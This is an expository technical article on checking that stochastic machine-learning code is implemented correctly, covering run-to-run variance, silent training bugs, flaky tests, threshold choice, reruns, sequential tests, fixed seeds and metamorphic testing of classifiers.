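# Verifying that a stochastic learning algorithm is implemented correctly

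## What it means for a learning algorithm to be implemented correctly

A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, such as the weights of a neural network, so that the model does better on some measure of success. Most modern learning algorithms are stochastic, meaning that they draw random numbers. An algorithm's specification, which may be a set of equations, the pseudocode in a paper or a reference program, defines what the code should compute. An implementation error is a difference between what the code computes and what the specification prescribes. Such errors are hard to find because two runs of correct code give different results, and because faulty code often learns anyway.

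Suppose a researcher rewrites a published image classifier from its description. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.90, and the new script reaches 0.89. The gap may come from chance, from tuning (for instance, the paper may leave out the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment), or from an error in the script. How to interpret it depends on how much scores vary between runs, which neither score shows. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times with different random choices. It scored about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points. A one-point gap between two single runs would then be about 2.7 standard deviations, which would rarely arise by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model to reason in Greek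 three times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, so one could infer almost nothing from a one-point gap between two such runs.

### Three separate questions

The researcher with the 0.89 could be asking whether the specification is a good one, whether the code follows it, or whether the trained model performs well. These questions can have different answers. For example, someone who specifies a learning rate ten times too high and codes it faithfully has a correct implementation of a poor algorithm. Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that a proof establishes correctness only relative to the specification, so even a mathematical proof that the code is correct does not show that the specification is good.

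*How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (Yan, 2020) separates the second question from the third by distinguishing written logic from learned logic. Its example program predicts who survived the Titanic. One test of written logic requires the program to reach 100% accuracy on ten training examples, which it has enough freedom to memorise. A test of learned logic requires the trained model to give a female passenger a higher chance of survival than an otherwise identical male one. Failing the memorisation test almost certainly means the code is wrong, but correct code can fail the second test if there is too little data.

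Anyone verifying code must first decide how much the specification covers, because this determines whether a fault is an implementation error or a bad specification. For example, papers write their updates in exact real numbers, but computers round. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *Plumbline*, a system that Amazon uses to check language model training. One setup they report kept its weights in a 16-bit format. Of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed, 92% kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. If the specification is the equation, this is an implementation error. If the specification includes the 16-bit format, the code follows it and the specification is at fault.

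### No oracle, and errors that training conceals

A test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether the output is right. This is easy for a sorting routine, because anyone can check whether a list is in order. It is harder for learning programs, which are written to find answers that nobody has yet. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) repeats Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would bother to write such a program if the right answer were already known. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, gives the example of a network that reaches 5% error on a new task. Its builders have no straightforward way to know whether 5% is what the algorithm should give. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) adds that training carries its state forward, so an error at one update affects every later update.

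Most of these programs learn by gradient descent, which makes the problem worse. A loss function L measures the model's mistakes as a single number, where lower is better. The gradient g lists the slope of L for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Each training step moves every parameter a little against its slope: θ ← θ − αg, where θ is the vector of parameters and α is the learning rate.

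*Practical Methodology* imagines a programmer who gets one part of this wrong. The network has weights w and biases b, which are constants added inside each layer. The weights get the proper update, but the programmer writes the bias update as b ← b − α, with the gradient missing, so the biases sink at every step whatever the data are. The model's output may still look reasonable, because the weights can adapt to compensate. A little calculus shows how. For a small step the loss changes by about

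ΔL ≈ −α (‖g_w‖² + Σ g_b)

where g_w holds the slopes for the weights and g_b those for the biases. The first term in the bracket is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. The second can have either sign, but the loss falls as long as the first outweighs it. In general, any sufficiently small step that makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the correct one lowers the loss, and a gradient that is wrong in one corner of a large network will often meet that condition.

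Real cases are similar. In one model that Wen and colleagues tested, the gradient for certain weights was eight times its correct size because the software summed an already summed quantity across eight processors. In another, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of a set of weight matrices. The matrices were square, so checking their shape could not reveal the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training. Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program that randomly mirrors training images to add variety but fails to adjust the labels to match. The network can still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its predictions.

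### Where the randomness comes in

Before training starts, the program fills the network with random initial weights. It then shuffles the data and may alter examples at random, as with the mirrored images. Some networks also switch off random units during training, a technique called dropout. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and samples one. When a program learns by acting in an environment, such as a game, the environment may also behave randomly.

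A seed controls all of these, because the generator is pseudo-random and the same seed gives the same draws. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that fixing the seeds makes the outcome identical if everything else stays the same. Parallel hardware often violates this condition. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum over thousands of lanes, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can change from run to run. This is one reason why language models can give different outputs even with sampling turned off, a behaviour that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines. Setting a seed doesn't fix the order. Summers and Dinneen could only remove this variation by switching it off in the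 library they used, which made the operations about 15% slower. A deterministic mode also doesn't guarantee the same results on other machines. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that a run can repeat perfectly on one processor and differ from the same run on another.

Rounding can make a network's final accuracy vary about as much as a fresh set of initial weights does. Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and measured the standard deviation in accuracy. It was 0.23 points for new initial weights alone, 0.25 for data order alone, and 0.22 for hardware effects alone, against 0.26 for everything together. They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. Training amplifies even a difference this small, and after three passes through the data the altered network had 41.27% accuracy and the original 30.85%. Both ended near 90%, and over many such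 runs the final scores varied roughly as much as they did with any other source. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in a language model with 300 million parameters, though from only five runs per condition. For very short training, the sources add up to some extent. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that after a single pass through the data, varying one source alone gave 25 to 40% less variance than varying all three.

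Controlling most of the randomness therefore does little to help find errors. If all of it is controlled, two runs of the same code agree bit for bit, and any discrepancy must come from a difference in the code or the settings. If any of it remains, the runs can drift as far apart as if none were controlled. *CertiSum* (2026) makes the same point about engineering practice: without determinism, random discrepancies are hard to tell from implementation errors. Even then, rerunning the code with a fixed seed won't expose an error, because the error repeats in every run.

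### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by taking actions in an environment and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each available action a probability. Training changes the policy so that the average reward rises. In a language model, the policy chooses the next word, and the reward may come only when the text is complete.

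The average reward is taken over the policy's own random choices. Computing its gradient exactly would usually require going through every possible sequence of events, so programs estimate it from a sample. The basic estimate for an action a with reward R is R · ∇ log π(a), where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing a and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This estimator is unbiased because its expected value is the true gradient. Errors are harder to trace here than in ordinary training because the policy produces its own data, so a wrong update also changes the data it learns from next.

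### The vocabulary of testing

Yan's program needs a small function that computes the Gini impurity of a group of labels, and this function is enough to introduce most of the terms. Gini impurity measures how mixed the group is. If a fraction p of the labels are 1 and the rest are 0, it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Yan's test checks that seven ones and one zero give 0.219. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Here it might check that a thousand random lists all give values between 0 and 0.5. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, after a particular change to the input. For example, swapping the zeros and ones must not change the impurity.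 Differential testing gives the same input to several implementations, such as Yan's function and one from a public library, and treats disagreement as a sign of error.

Engineers check how good such tests are by running them on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate error each. One mutant might compute p(1 − p), without the factor of two. This mutant passes the property-based test, since its values lie between 0 and 0.25, and it also satisfies the metamorphic relation. The unit test catches the error because the mutant returns 0.109. The differential test catches it unless the other library has the same error. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during its tests, is a weaker measure of test quality. A single test on eight identical labels runs every line of the function but misses the error, because the correct and mutated formulas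 both give 0.

None of these examples involves chance. When code draws random numbers, a test of it may pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Engineers call such a test flaky. Yan later builds a random forest, which trains many trees on random portions of the data. Correct code can fail one of the forest's tests on an unlucky draw, because the test requires accuracy to rise as the forest grows from 1 tree to 3, 7 and 15.

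The false alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it fails although the code is correct, and its power is the probability that it fails when a given error is present. If accuracy is normally distributed for the classifier that averages 90.0% with a standard deviation of 0.26 points, a test that rejects any run below 89.5% has a false alarm rate of about 3%. Its power is about 97% against an error that lowers accuracy by one point, and about 12% against an error that lowers it by 0.2 points. Three runs of the Greek model gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so a single-run test with the same false alarm rate would have a power below 5% against a one-point loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that finding even a 3.2-point difference, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, would take about 40 training runs of each version.

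### Final scores and known values

The calculations above concern tests on the final score. A test on one component can separate correct code from incorrect code much more clearly if someone can work out what the component should produce, even if its output is random. For example, a policy might have two actions and one parameter θ, and pick the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0. At that point, the estimator from the section on rewards returns 0.5 for the first action and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.25, which matches the slope. A program that doubles the gradient by mistake averages 0.5. With 10,000 draws, which take a moment, the correct program's average has a standard error of 0.0025, so the two programs'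 averages are 100 of those standard errors apart. In a full training run, the same mistake acts like a doubled learning rate, and the score might even improve.

Some parts of an implementation can be checked against known values. Karpathy recommends checking the loss before any training. A classifier that starts with no preference among n classes should have a loss of −log(1/n), or 2.303 for ten classes. A programmer who has written a gradient by hand can compare it with a finite difference, (f(x + ε/2) − f(x − ε/2))/ε, which needs only the function and a small ε. Wen and colleagues train for one step at a learning rate of 0 and require the saved model to equal the original bit for bit.

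Tran and Dang used both kinds of check on two independently written training systems that fine-tuned the same language model. Before training, the two systems' losses matched to six decimal places, at 3.672389. During training, their losses differed by 0.134% on average. Tran and Dang concede that calling this difference small is a judgement, because they never measured how far two runs of one system differ under different seeds, a baseline that the comparison before training does not need.

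Figures from Amazon support the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without an error message and with a falling loss. Checks of one part against a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32, while checks on whole runs were the first to find one. The comparison slightly favored the checks on parts, because the whole-run checks tested only whether training was stable and ignored the value of the loss. A rule about the starting loss would have caught the swapped matrices at once. Whole runs were also the first to expose each of the nine failures that depended on the length of the training texts, though most of those failures were not silent.

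A component check also misses errors outside the component. In one collection of real bugs, *torchtest2* (2026), a tool that tests a model before training, detected all three silent errors within its scope. Six others were outside the model, including a script that shuffled inputs and labels independently. The most damaging of the 17 faults that Tran and Dang found was also outside the model. One system put its training text in a generic chat format instead of the one the model had learned. Every training metric had looked healthy, but correcting the format changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic faults.

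## Flaky tests in machine learning libraries

Libraries that implement learning algorithms usually include some tests of whole training runs. A typical one trains a small model and checks that its score exceeds a fixed threshold. After each code change, a server runs all the tests as part of a build, which breaks if any test fails. Because training is random, correct code sometimes fails these tests and breaks the build. Tests that can pass or fail on the same code are called flaky, and they are common even in ordinary software. Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, report that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky. At GitHub in 2020, flaky tests broke at least one build for one in eleven code changes.

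Suppose that correct code scores 0.90 on average, that the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that a test requires a single run to score above 0.85. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so correct code fails the test 0.6% of the time. If a library has 100 such tests, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9938¹⁰⁰, or 46%, so nearly half of all builds would fail even though the code is correct. An error that lowers the average score by 0.01 would still pass the test 97.7% of the time.

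The 46% figure is correct only if the tests fail independently. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), a study of general software, found that 75% of flaky tests belong to clusters that tend to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. In general software, many tests can share one cause. Clustering would concentrate the false alarms in fewer builds. Tests that fail because of their own random draws are closer to independent. The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare two programs on many games at once.

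### How developers respond

Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, searched 345 projects built on PyTorch or on one of three frameworks for statistical modelling. They found 75 bug reports and code changes that dealt with flaky tests, in 20 projects. The algorithm's own randomness, usually during training, caused the flakiness in 45 of the 75. Another 5 involved floating-point arithmetic, 4 the misuse of a library function, 2 inconsistent seeds, 2 parallel threads and 1 specialised hardware. The remaining 16 had causes found in any software, such as network delays, or no clear cause.

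One of the 45 comes from garage, a reinforcement learning toolkit. The test trains an agent on a simple control task and requires an average score above 20. The agent sometimes picks a random action, so it occasionally scores 20 or below even when the code is correct.

Developers made 49 repairs to tests with this kind of cause. They adjusted the threshold in 14 cases, fixed a seed in 11, set the test to rerun after a failure in 9, and changed a setting such as the length of training in 8. They removed or disabled the test in 5 cases and corrected a mistake in it in 2. None of the repairs changed the code under test.

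That may have been right each time, but an intermittent failure can also come from a real error that only some random draws expose. Of the 5 repairs for floating-point problems, 3 did change the code. GPyTorch's loss calculation, for example, mishandled undefined values that arose only in some runs. A looser threshold or an automatic rerun can hide an error of this kind as easily as a false alarm.

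### Estimating how often a test fails

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know how often the test fails. FLASH, a tool built by Dutta and colleagues to estimate this, looks for assertions that compare a computed value with an approximate limit. It runs each test 30 times with different seeds, recording the value and whether the test passed. To check whether the values have stabilized, it compares the average of the first 10% with the average of the last 50%. If the difference is large relative to the spread, FLASH adds runs in batches of 10, up to a maximum of about 500. Finally, it fits an empirical distribution to the recorded values and takes the share beyond the assertion's limit as the failure probability. It reports a test as flaky if any run failed or if this probability exceeds a user-chosen level.

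FLASH averaged about 45 runs per assertion. In the latest versions of the 20 projects, it found 32 failing tests. Of these, 11 were previously unreported flaky tests, and developers confirmed 10 of them. The other 21 failures came from the researchers' set-up or from known flaky tests.

Thirty runs will often miss a rare failure. In the worked example, they would include a failing run only 17% of the time, and even 200 runs would all pass 29% of the time. The scores are more informative than the pass/fail results. A normal curve fitted to 30 scores would typically give an estimated failure rate between about 0.2% and 1.7%, even if every run had passed. But this works only if the extreme scores follow the normal curve, which 30 runs cannot establish.

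### Choosing a threshold

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021), in *FLEX*, address this problem with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use for floods. Their tool keeps only the values beyond some cut-off T and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it:

P(X − T > y | X > T) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the tested value, s sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets its shape. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/s). For a large class of distributions, the approximation improves as T moves further into the tail, so the method doesn't require knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution. If ξ is clearly positive, extreme values are too common to set a useful limit, and the tool collects more runs or uses another remedy.

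One test in pyPESTO, a library for estimating model parameters, measures the distance between the distribution that a sampling program produces and the true one. The test required this distance to be below 0.1 and failed in 17 of 500 runs. FLEX, a tool for repairing flaky tests, estimated from 100 runs that the distance would stay below 0.2 in 99.9% of runs, and a million further runs were consistent with this estimate. The developers accepted the new limit. Across 35 flaky tests, FLEX proposed repairs for 28 and classified the limits in the other 7 as already loose enough.

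FLEX assumes that the code is correct. In the worked example, a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of 0.838. If the error that lowers scores by 0.01 had already been present when the tool collected its scores, the threshold would have been 0.828, and the test would have treated the faulty scores as normal.

Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through. When the code is correct, moving the threshold from 0.85 to 0.83 would cut the share of broken builds from 46% to about 2%. But the test would catch an error that lowers the score by 0.05 only 16% of the time, down from 50%. Developers of the anonymity network Tor greatly reduced false alarms in tests of their random distributions but made the tests less useful in the process, according to the Tor Project's *Improve our handling of stochastic tests*.

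*FASER*, by Xia, Dutta and colleagues, describes a tool that chooses a test's threshold by considering both missed bugs and false failures. It generates mutants and keeps those that change the distribution of the tested value without crashing the program. A random test catches a mutant with some probability, so the tool averages the test's chance of failing over these mutants. It then looks for the threshold that maximizes a weighted sum of this average and the chance that correct code passes, while requiring correct code to pass at least 99% of the time.

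One of the tests comes from CleverHans, a library of attacks that alter a model's input to change its answer. The test passes if the model keeps its original answer on fewer than 50% of the altered inputs. With correct code, the figure never exceeded 24%. Xia and colleagues deliberately introduced a bug by changing a minus sign to a plus, which made the attack start from the wrong range of values and weakened it, but the test still passed. Their tool proposed a limit of 29%, which raised the average chance of catching such deliberate bugs from 77% to 88%.

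The tool found better thresholds for 23 of 87 tests, raising their average chance of catching a mutant from 36% to 52%. Developers had apparently chosen some of the original thresholds to avoid false alarms, with little regard for statistical power. Even with the better thresholds, these tests would miss nearly half of the mutants, all of which had a measurable effect on the output.

Where to put assertions also matters. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) describes NBTestGen, a tool that writes assertions for data analysis notebooks and allows for random variation. Checking only the final score may miss errors in intermediate steps, but checking every intermediate value makes the notebook hard to use, so the tool has to choose which values to check.

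### Reruns and averages

A common plugin for the Python testing tool pytest reruns a failed test and reports a failure only if the reruns fail too. If a test fails with probability p and the developer wants at least one run to pass with probability C or higher, FLEX calculates the number of runs as log(1 − C)/log p, rounded up. In the worked example, two runs are enough for C = 0.9999.

If the developer requires three failures in a row, each with a new seed, the false alarm rate falls to 0.0062³, or about one in four million. But the error that lowers the average score by 0.01 would cause three failures with probability 0.0228³, about one in 85,000, so the test will almost never find it. Reruns do less harm when the error is large. If the average score fell to 0.80, three runs in a row would fail 98% of the time.

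Dutta (2023), in *Randomness-Aware Testing of Machine Learning-Based Systems*, still prefers reruns to fixed seeds, partly because the server can log the first failure for someone to investigate later. Such a log has some value, since first runs would fail 2.3% of the time with the error present and 0.6% without it. However, telling these rates apart with a false alarm rate of 0.001 and a power of 0.9 would take roughly 900 runs.

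Averaging the scores does the same job with far fewer runs. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one run. To detect a drop of size δ in the average score, a test needs

n = ((z₁ + z₂)σ/δ)²

where z₁ is 3.09 for a false alarm rate of 0.001 and z₂ is 1.28 for a power of 0.9. With σ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, this gives 77 runs, and the test should fail if their average is below about 0.893. A lower false alarm rate is fairly cheap. At 0.001, 100 tests still break almost 10% of builds. At 0.0001 they break 1%, and each needs about 100 runs instead of 77. Smaller errors are expensive, because halving δ quadruples n.

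The formula also assumes that someone knows the correct average. Some algorithms have outputs with a known distribution, such as samplers for simple Bayesian models, but the average score of a training run usually has to be measured. Comparing the new code with an old version takes about twice as many runs of each version (153), because both averages are uncertain. If the old version has the same error, the comparison will not find it.

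Evaluations of AI agents also need many repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, at a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 percentage points and 36 to detect a gain of 1. A 5% false alarm rate may suit a single experiment, but 100 independent tests at that rate would break more than 99% of builds even if the code were correct.

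Shorter runs also help. Random tests account for more than 31% of the time that machine learning projects spend on testing, according to Xia and colleagues. *TERA*, by Dutta, Selvam and colleagues, presents a tool that makes such tests faster without making them flakier.

### Stopping early

Many of the 77 runs are unnecessary when the evidence is clear from the start. But an ordinary test does not allow a developer to check the results after each run and choose when to stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which concerns driver assistance systems, explains that every extra look gives a system another opportunity to pass by chance. When a test looks for errors, each extra look is instead another chance for a false alarm. Five looks at a nominal rate of 5% produce a false alarm about 14% of the time.

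*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines a sequential test as a rule whose probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, whenever the user stops. The best-known example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each run, it updates the logarithm of the probability of the results if the error is present divided by their probability if it is absent. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the stopping points as ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the false alarm rate and β is the miss rate.

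In the worked example, each run adds 25 × (0.895 − score) to the total. A score of 0.90 lowers the total by 0.125, and a score of 0.85 raises it by 1.125. The test fails if the total rises to 6.80 and passes if it falls to −2.30. On average, correct code passes after roughly 20 runs, and code with the error fails after roughly 50.

| Test | False alarm rate | Builds broken by 100 tests | Power, error of 0.01 | Power, error of 0.05 | Runs on correct code |
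|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run above 0.85 | 0.6% | 46% | 2.3% | 50% | 1 |
| One run above 0.83 | 0.02% | 2% | 0.1% | 16% | 1 |
| Three failures in a row at 0.85 | 0.00002% | 0.002% | 0.001% | 12.5% | about 1 |
| Average of 77 runs above 0.893 | 0.1% | 10% | 90% | nearly 100% | 77 |
| Sequential test | 0.1% | 10% | 90% | nearly 100% | about 20 |

Dutta and colleagues considered Wald's test for FLASH but rejected it. They calculated that, if applied to passes and failures, it would need at least 100 runs to decide whether a test fails more than 1% of the time. It would also need those runs for tests whose values never vary. The version of Wald's test in the example is faster because it uses the scores, but it requires knowing their average and standard deviation in advance.

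The method is most attractive when runs cost money. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to test AI agents, for which one trial can cost $0.01 to $1.00. It reports a drop only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

### Fixed seeds

Fixing the seed removes the randomness, so the test doesn't have to allow for it. Suppose the example code scores 0.9127 with seed 42, and a developer records this number and requires every later version to reproduce it. A single run can then detect an error that lowers the score to 0.9027, whereas averaging needed 77 runs. As long as the hardware and the other software stay the same, chance causes no false alarms. This works well for checking changes that shouldn't affect the results, such as a tidier version of the same calculation. Dutta also recommends fixed seeds for functions that promise reproducible output, since two calls with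 the same seed should return the same numbers.

A test that fixes the random seed and requires an exact result compares the code only with its own past behavior. PySyft, a library for training on data that stays with its owners, once had a test that required the loss to fall over six training steps, as it ought to. Because the test sometimes failed, the developers fixed the seed at 42, cut the steps to two and required the loss to equal 0.18085284531116486. The new test detects any change in that loss, but if the code was wrong when the developers recorded the number, the test will pass while the error remains and fail when someone corrects it.

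A test with a fixed seed also checks only one sequence of random draws. Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022), in *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, looked for tests whose results depend on the seed. They collected 114 projects and ran each test up to 500 times with its seeds and 500 times without them. Dutta's fuller account reports that, in the 84 projects that finished in time, 461 tests always passed with their seeds but failed at least once without them. When run without seeds, 195 of these failed every time, although many of the 195 came from one project and some were tests of reproducibility, which need a seed. Another 143 failed in fewer than 5% of runs, and Dutta suggests that small adjustments could repair many of these.

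In at least two cases, the seed hid a fault. A test in TensorNetwork, a library for calculations with large arrays, failed in 519 of 1,000 runs without the seed, revealing that the code was cutting off part of a result. In geomstats, a geometry library, a test of whether random points lay in a given space failed in 42 of 1,000 runs because its tolerance of 0.000001 was too strict for the 32-bit arithmetic of one of the library's supported frameworks.

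Tests with fixed seeds can still raise false alarms when the code changes. The Turing Way's *Challenges and exceptional cases in testing* describes a function that uses two random numbers for one calculation and the next five for another. If a programmer changes the first calculation to use three, the second receives different numbers and its result changes, even though the calculation is still correct.

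The developers of PsyNeuLink, a library for modelling the brain, had updated one expected value several times for such reasons. When Dutta and colleagues proposed a wider tolerance, the developers refused. They wanted to see and investigate every change in the random sequence, and to update the value only if their code was not at fault. That policy is sound if someone investigates each time, but a developer who only copies the new value into the test may record an error as the expected result.

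Fixing the seed but keeping the old threshold loses most of the benefit of fixing it. A run that scores 0.9127 would have to lose more than 0.06 before it fell below a threshold of 0.85. Dutta examined 56 of the 461 tests in detail, and 44 of them compared the result with a fixed value or range. A compromise is to draw and log a new seed for every run, so that the test covers many sequences and a developer can still repeat a failure. This brings back false alarms, which developers then have to limit by adjusting the threshold or the number of runs.

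Many research projects lack even a basic check of this kind. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) planted 23 reproducibility errors in research code, and the projects' own checks caught 2. They missed all 5 changes to a random seed, which comparing the output with a recorded one would normally expose.

### When the same seed gives a different result

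An exact comparison fails if a run does not repeat exactly. On graphics processors, this can happen even on a single machine because the order of addition can change between runs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which two PyTorch operations, scatter_reduce and index_add, were the main sources of variation. Their results differed between runs by up to about 0.000003 and 0.000005, respectively.

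The result can also depend on how many inputs the processor handles at once, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found for programs that generate images. Results also differ between processors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries choose different routines for different chips, and that matrix-multiplication circuits round differently from one Nvidia generation to the next. Some nominally 32-bit calculations also round their inputs to a shorter format unless the programmer turns this off.

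PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which replaces nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones where it can and otherwise stops with an error. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the guarantee of reproducible results holds only within a single PyTorch release on a single platform.

Stronger guarantees slow computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that one method for fixing the order of addition reduces matrix multiplication speed by about 20%. *Kernel Contracts* cites a slowdown of up to 37.9% in the gradient calculation for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Some developers accept such slowdowns even for large models. DeepSeek-V4's training software, for example, is deterministic from end to end, and its results do not depend on how the processor groups the inputs.

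Because training amplifies rounding differences, the run that scored 0.9127 with seed 42 could score 0.88 or 0.93 on a different processor. The developer must then record a new expected value and again risks recording an error. A seeded check on a single operation is easier to maintain. If its outputs are around 1, a tolerance of 0.00001 would allow the differences measured on the H100 and still reveal a missing factor of two.

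## Metamorphic and property-based tests on classifiers and forecasters

Metamorphic relations can expose errors that were in the code from the start, whereas a recorded result can only reveal later changes. They compare two outputs of the same program, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for either. For example, many classifiers should make the same predictions whatever the order of their training examples. A tester can train such a classifier on the original data and on a shuffled copy, then compare the predictions. If a loop stops one example too early, it leaves out a different example each time, so some predictions may change.

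### Relations that a classifier must satisfy

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) cites early tests of this kind. Xie, Murphy and colleagues tested k-nearest neighbour and naive Bayes classifiers in 2009 and 2011, and Murphy and Kaiser tested a linear support vector machine in 2010. Typical relations involve shuffling the training examples, renaming the classes, or multiplying one feature (one of the input numbers) by a positive constant throughout the data. The algorithm's formulas determine which relations correct code must satisfy.

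A k-nearest neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to a new one and predicts the most common class among them. The order of the examples and the names of the classes affect neither the distances nor the class counts. But if two examples are equally far away and only one can be included in the k, a program may take whichever comes first in the file, so correct code can fail a test that shuffles the examples. Rescaling a feature can legitimately change the predictions. For example, converting heights from metres to centimetres makes every difference in height 100 times larger, which can change which examples are closest.

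Gaussian naive Bayes fits a normal curve to each feature within each class. Its score for class k is

πₖ × ∏ⱼ (1/σⱼₖ) exp(−(xⱼ − μⱼₖ)²/(2σⱼₖ²))

where πₖ is the share of training examples in the class, xⱼ is the new example's value of feature j, and μⱼₖ and σⱼₖ are that feature's mean and standard deviation in the class. Multiplying one feature by c multiplies its x, μ and σ by c. The exponent stays the same, and every class's score falls by the same factor c, so the ranking of the classes can't change. Here the rescaling relation is exact.

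If a programmer divides by σ instead of σ² in the exponent, the exponent grows with c, and the rescaling test can expose the error. But if the programmer writes 1/σ² instead of 1/σ in front of the exponential, every score falls by a factor of c², the ranking stays the same and the test passes. The classifier still misclassifies some examples because it favours classes with a small spread.

| Algorithm | Shuffle the examples | Rename the classes | Rescale one feature |
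|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | Same predictions, except for ties | Same predictions, except for ties | May change |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | Same predictions | Same predictions | Same predictions |
| Support vector machine, two classes | Same predictions | Same predictions | May change |
| Neural network with random initial weights | Same distribution over seeds, if the program shuffles anyway | Same distribution over seeds | May change |

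### Planted errors in image classifiers

Dwarakanath and colleagues tested two publicly available programs. One uses a support vector machine to recognise handwritten digits in images of 8 by 8 pixels. This algorithm draws a boundary between two classes and gives a new image x the score

D(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

The xᵢ are the training images, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. Training determines αᵢ and b. The kernel K measures how similar two images are, and training uses the images only through K, so any change that leaves K the same must leave the scores the same. The linear kernel multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change K. The radial kernel, a common alternative, depends only on the differences between corresponding pixels, so adding the same constant to every pixel doesn't change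 K. Both relations are exact, and the researchers tolerated a difference of only 0.000001.

The other program is a ResNet, a deep neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It subtracts each image's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying a test image by a positive constant must not change the output. This relation is also exact, and checking it needs no retraining. Two further relations need retraining. One reorders the red, green and blue channels of every image, and the other transposes or rotates every image.

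The argument for reordering the colours is that the network's first layer multiplies the three channels by weights and adds up the results, so the output stays the same if the weights swap places along with the colours. With a fixed seed, though, the first channel gets the same random initial weights whichever colour it holds, so reordering only the colours has the same effect as starting from different weights. A tester could reorder the initial weights too. The two runs would then differ only by rounding, which stays small if the tester compares them after a few steps.

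Dwarakanath and colleagues accepted an approximate relation instead. They fixed the seed and trained on a CPU, because results on a GPU still varied. For each program, they calculated the standard deviation of the test loss across the six colour orders at each recorded step and kept the largest value. They did the same for the eight orientations. On correct code, this figure never exceeded 4.8 in seven combinations of network and data. They counted a mutant as caught if its figure exceeded 9, and any threshold from 5 to 9 would have caught the same number. One run took about 10 hours even with a tenth of the data, and the 392 runs in the study took 163 days of computing.

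The tests caught 20 of 28 mutants, or 71%. They caught all 12 mutants of the support vector machine but only 8 of the 16 mutants of the ResNet. The 12 were six mutants, each counted once for each of two kernels, and all six read the labels from the wrong column of the data file. One of them used the value of a pixel as the label. Rearranging the pixels put a different pixel in that column, which changed the labels and exposed the error.

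The missed mutants included all four that altered the network's architecture. One of these padded the wrong dimension, which gave the network extra parameters. The altered network still processes the three colours in the same way, so reordering them affects it no more than the correct network. Reading too few training files or lowering the learning rate at the wrong time would also affect every colour order equally. A program can compute the wrong function and still satisfy a relation, as the naive Bayes classifier with 1/σ² does.

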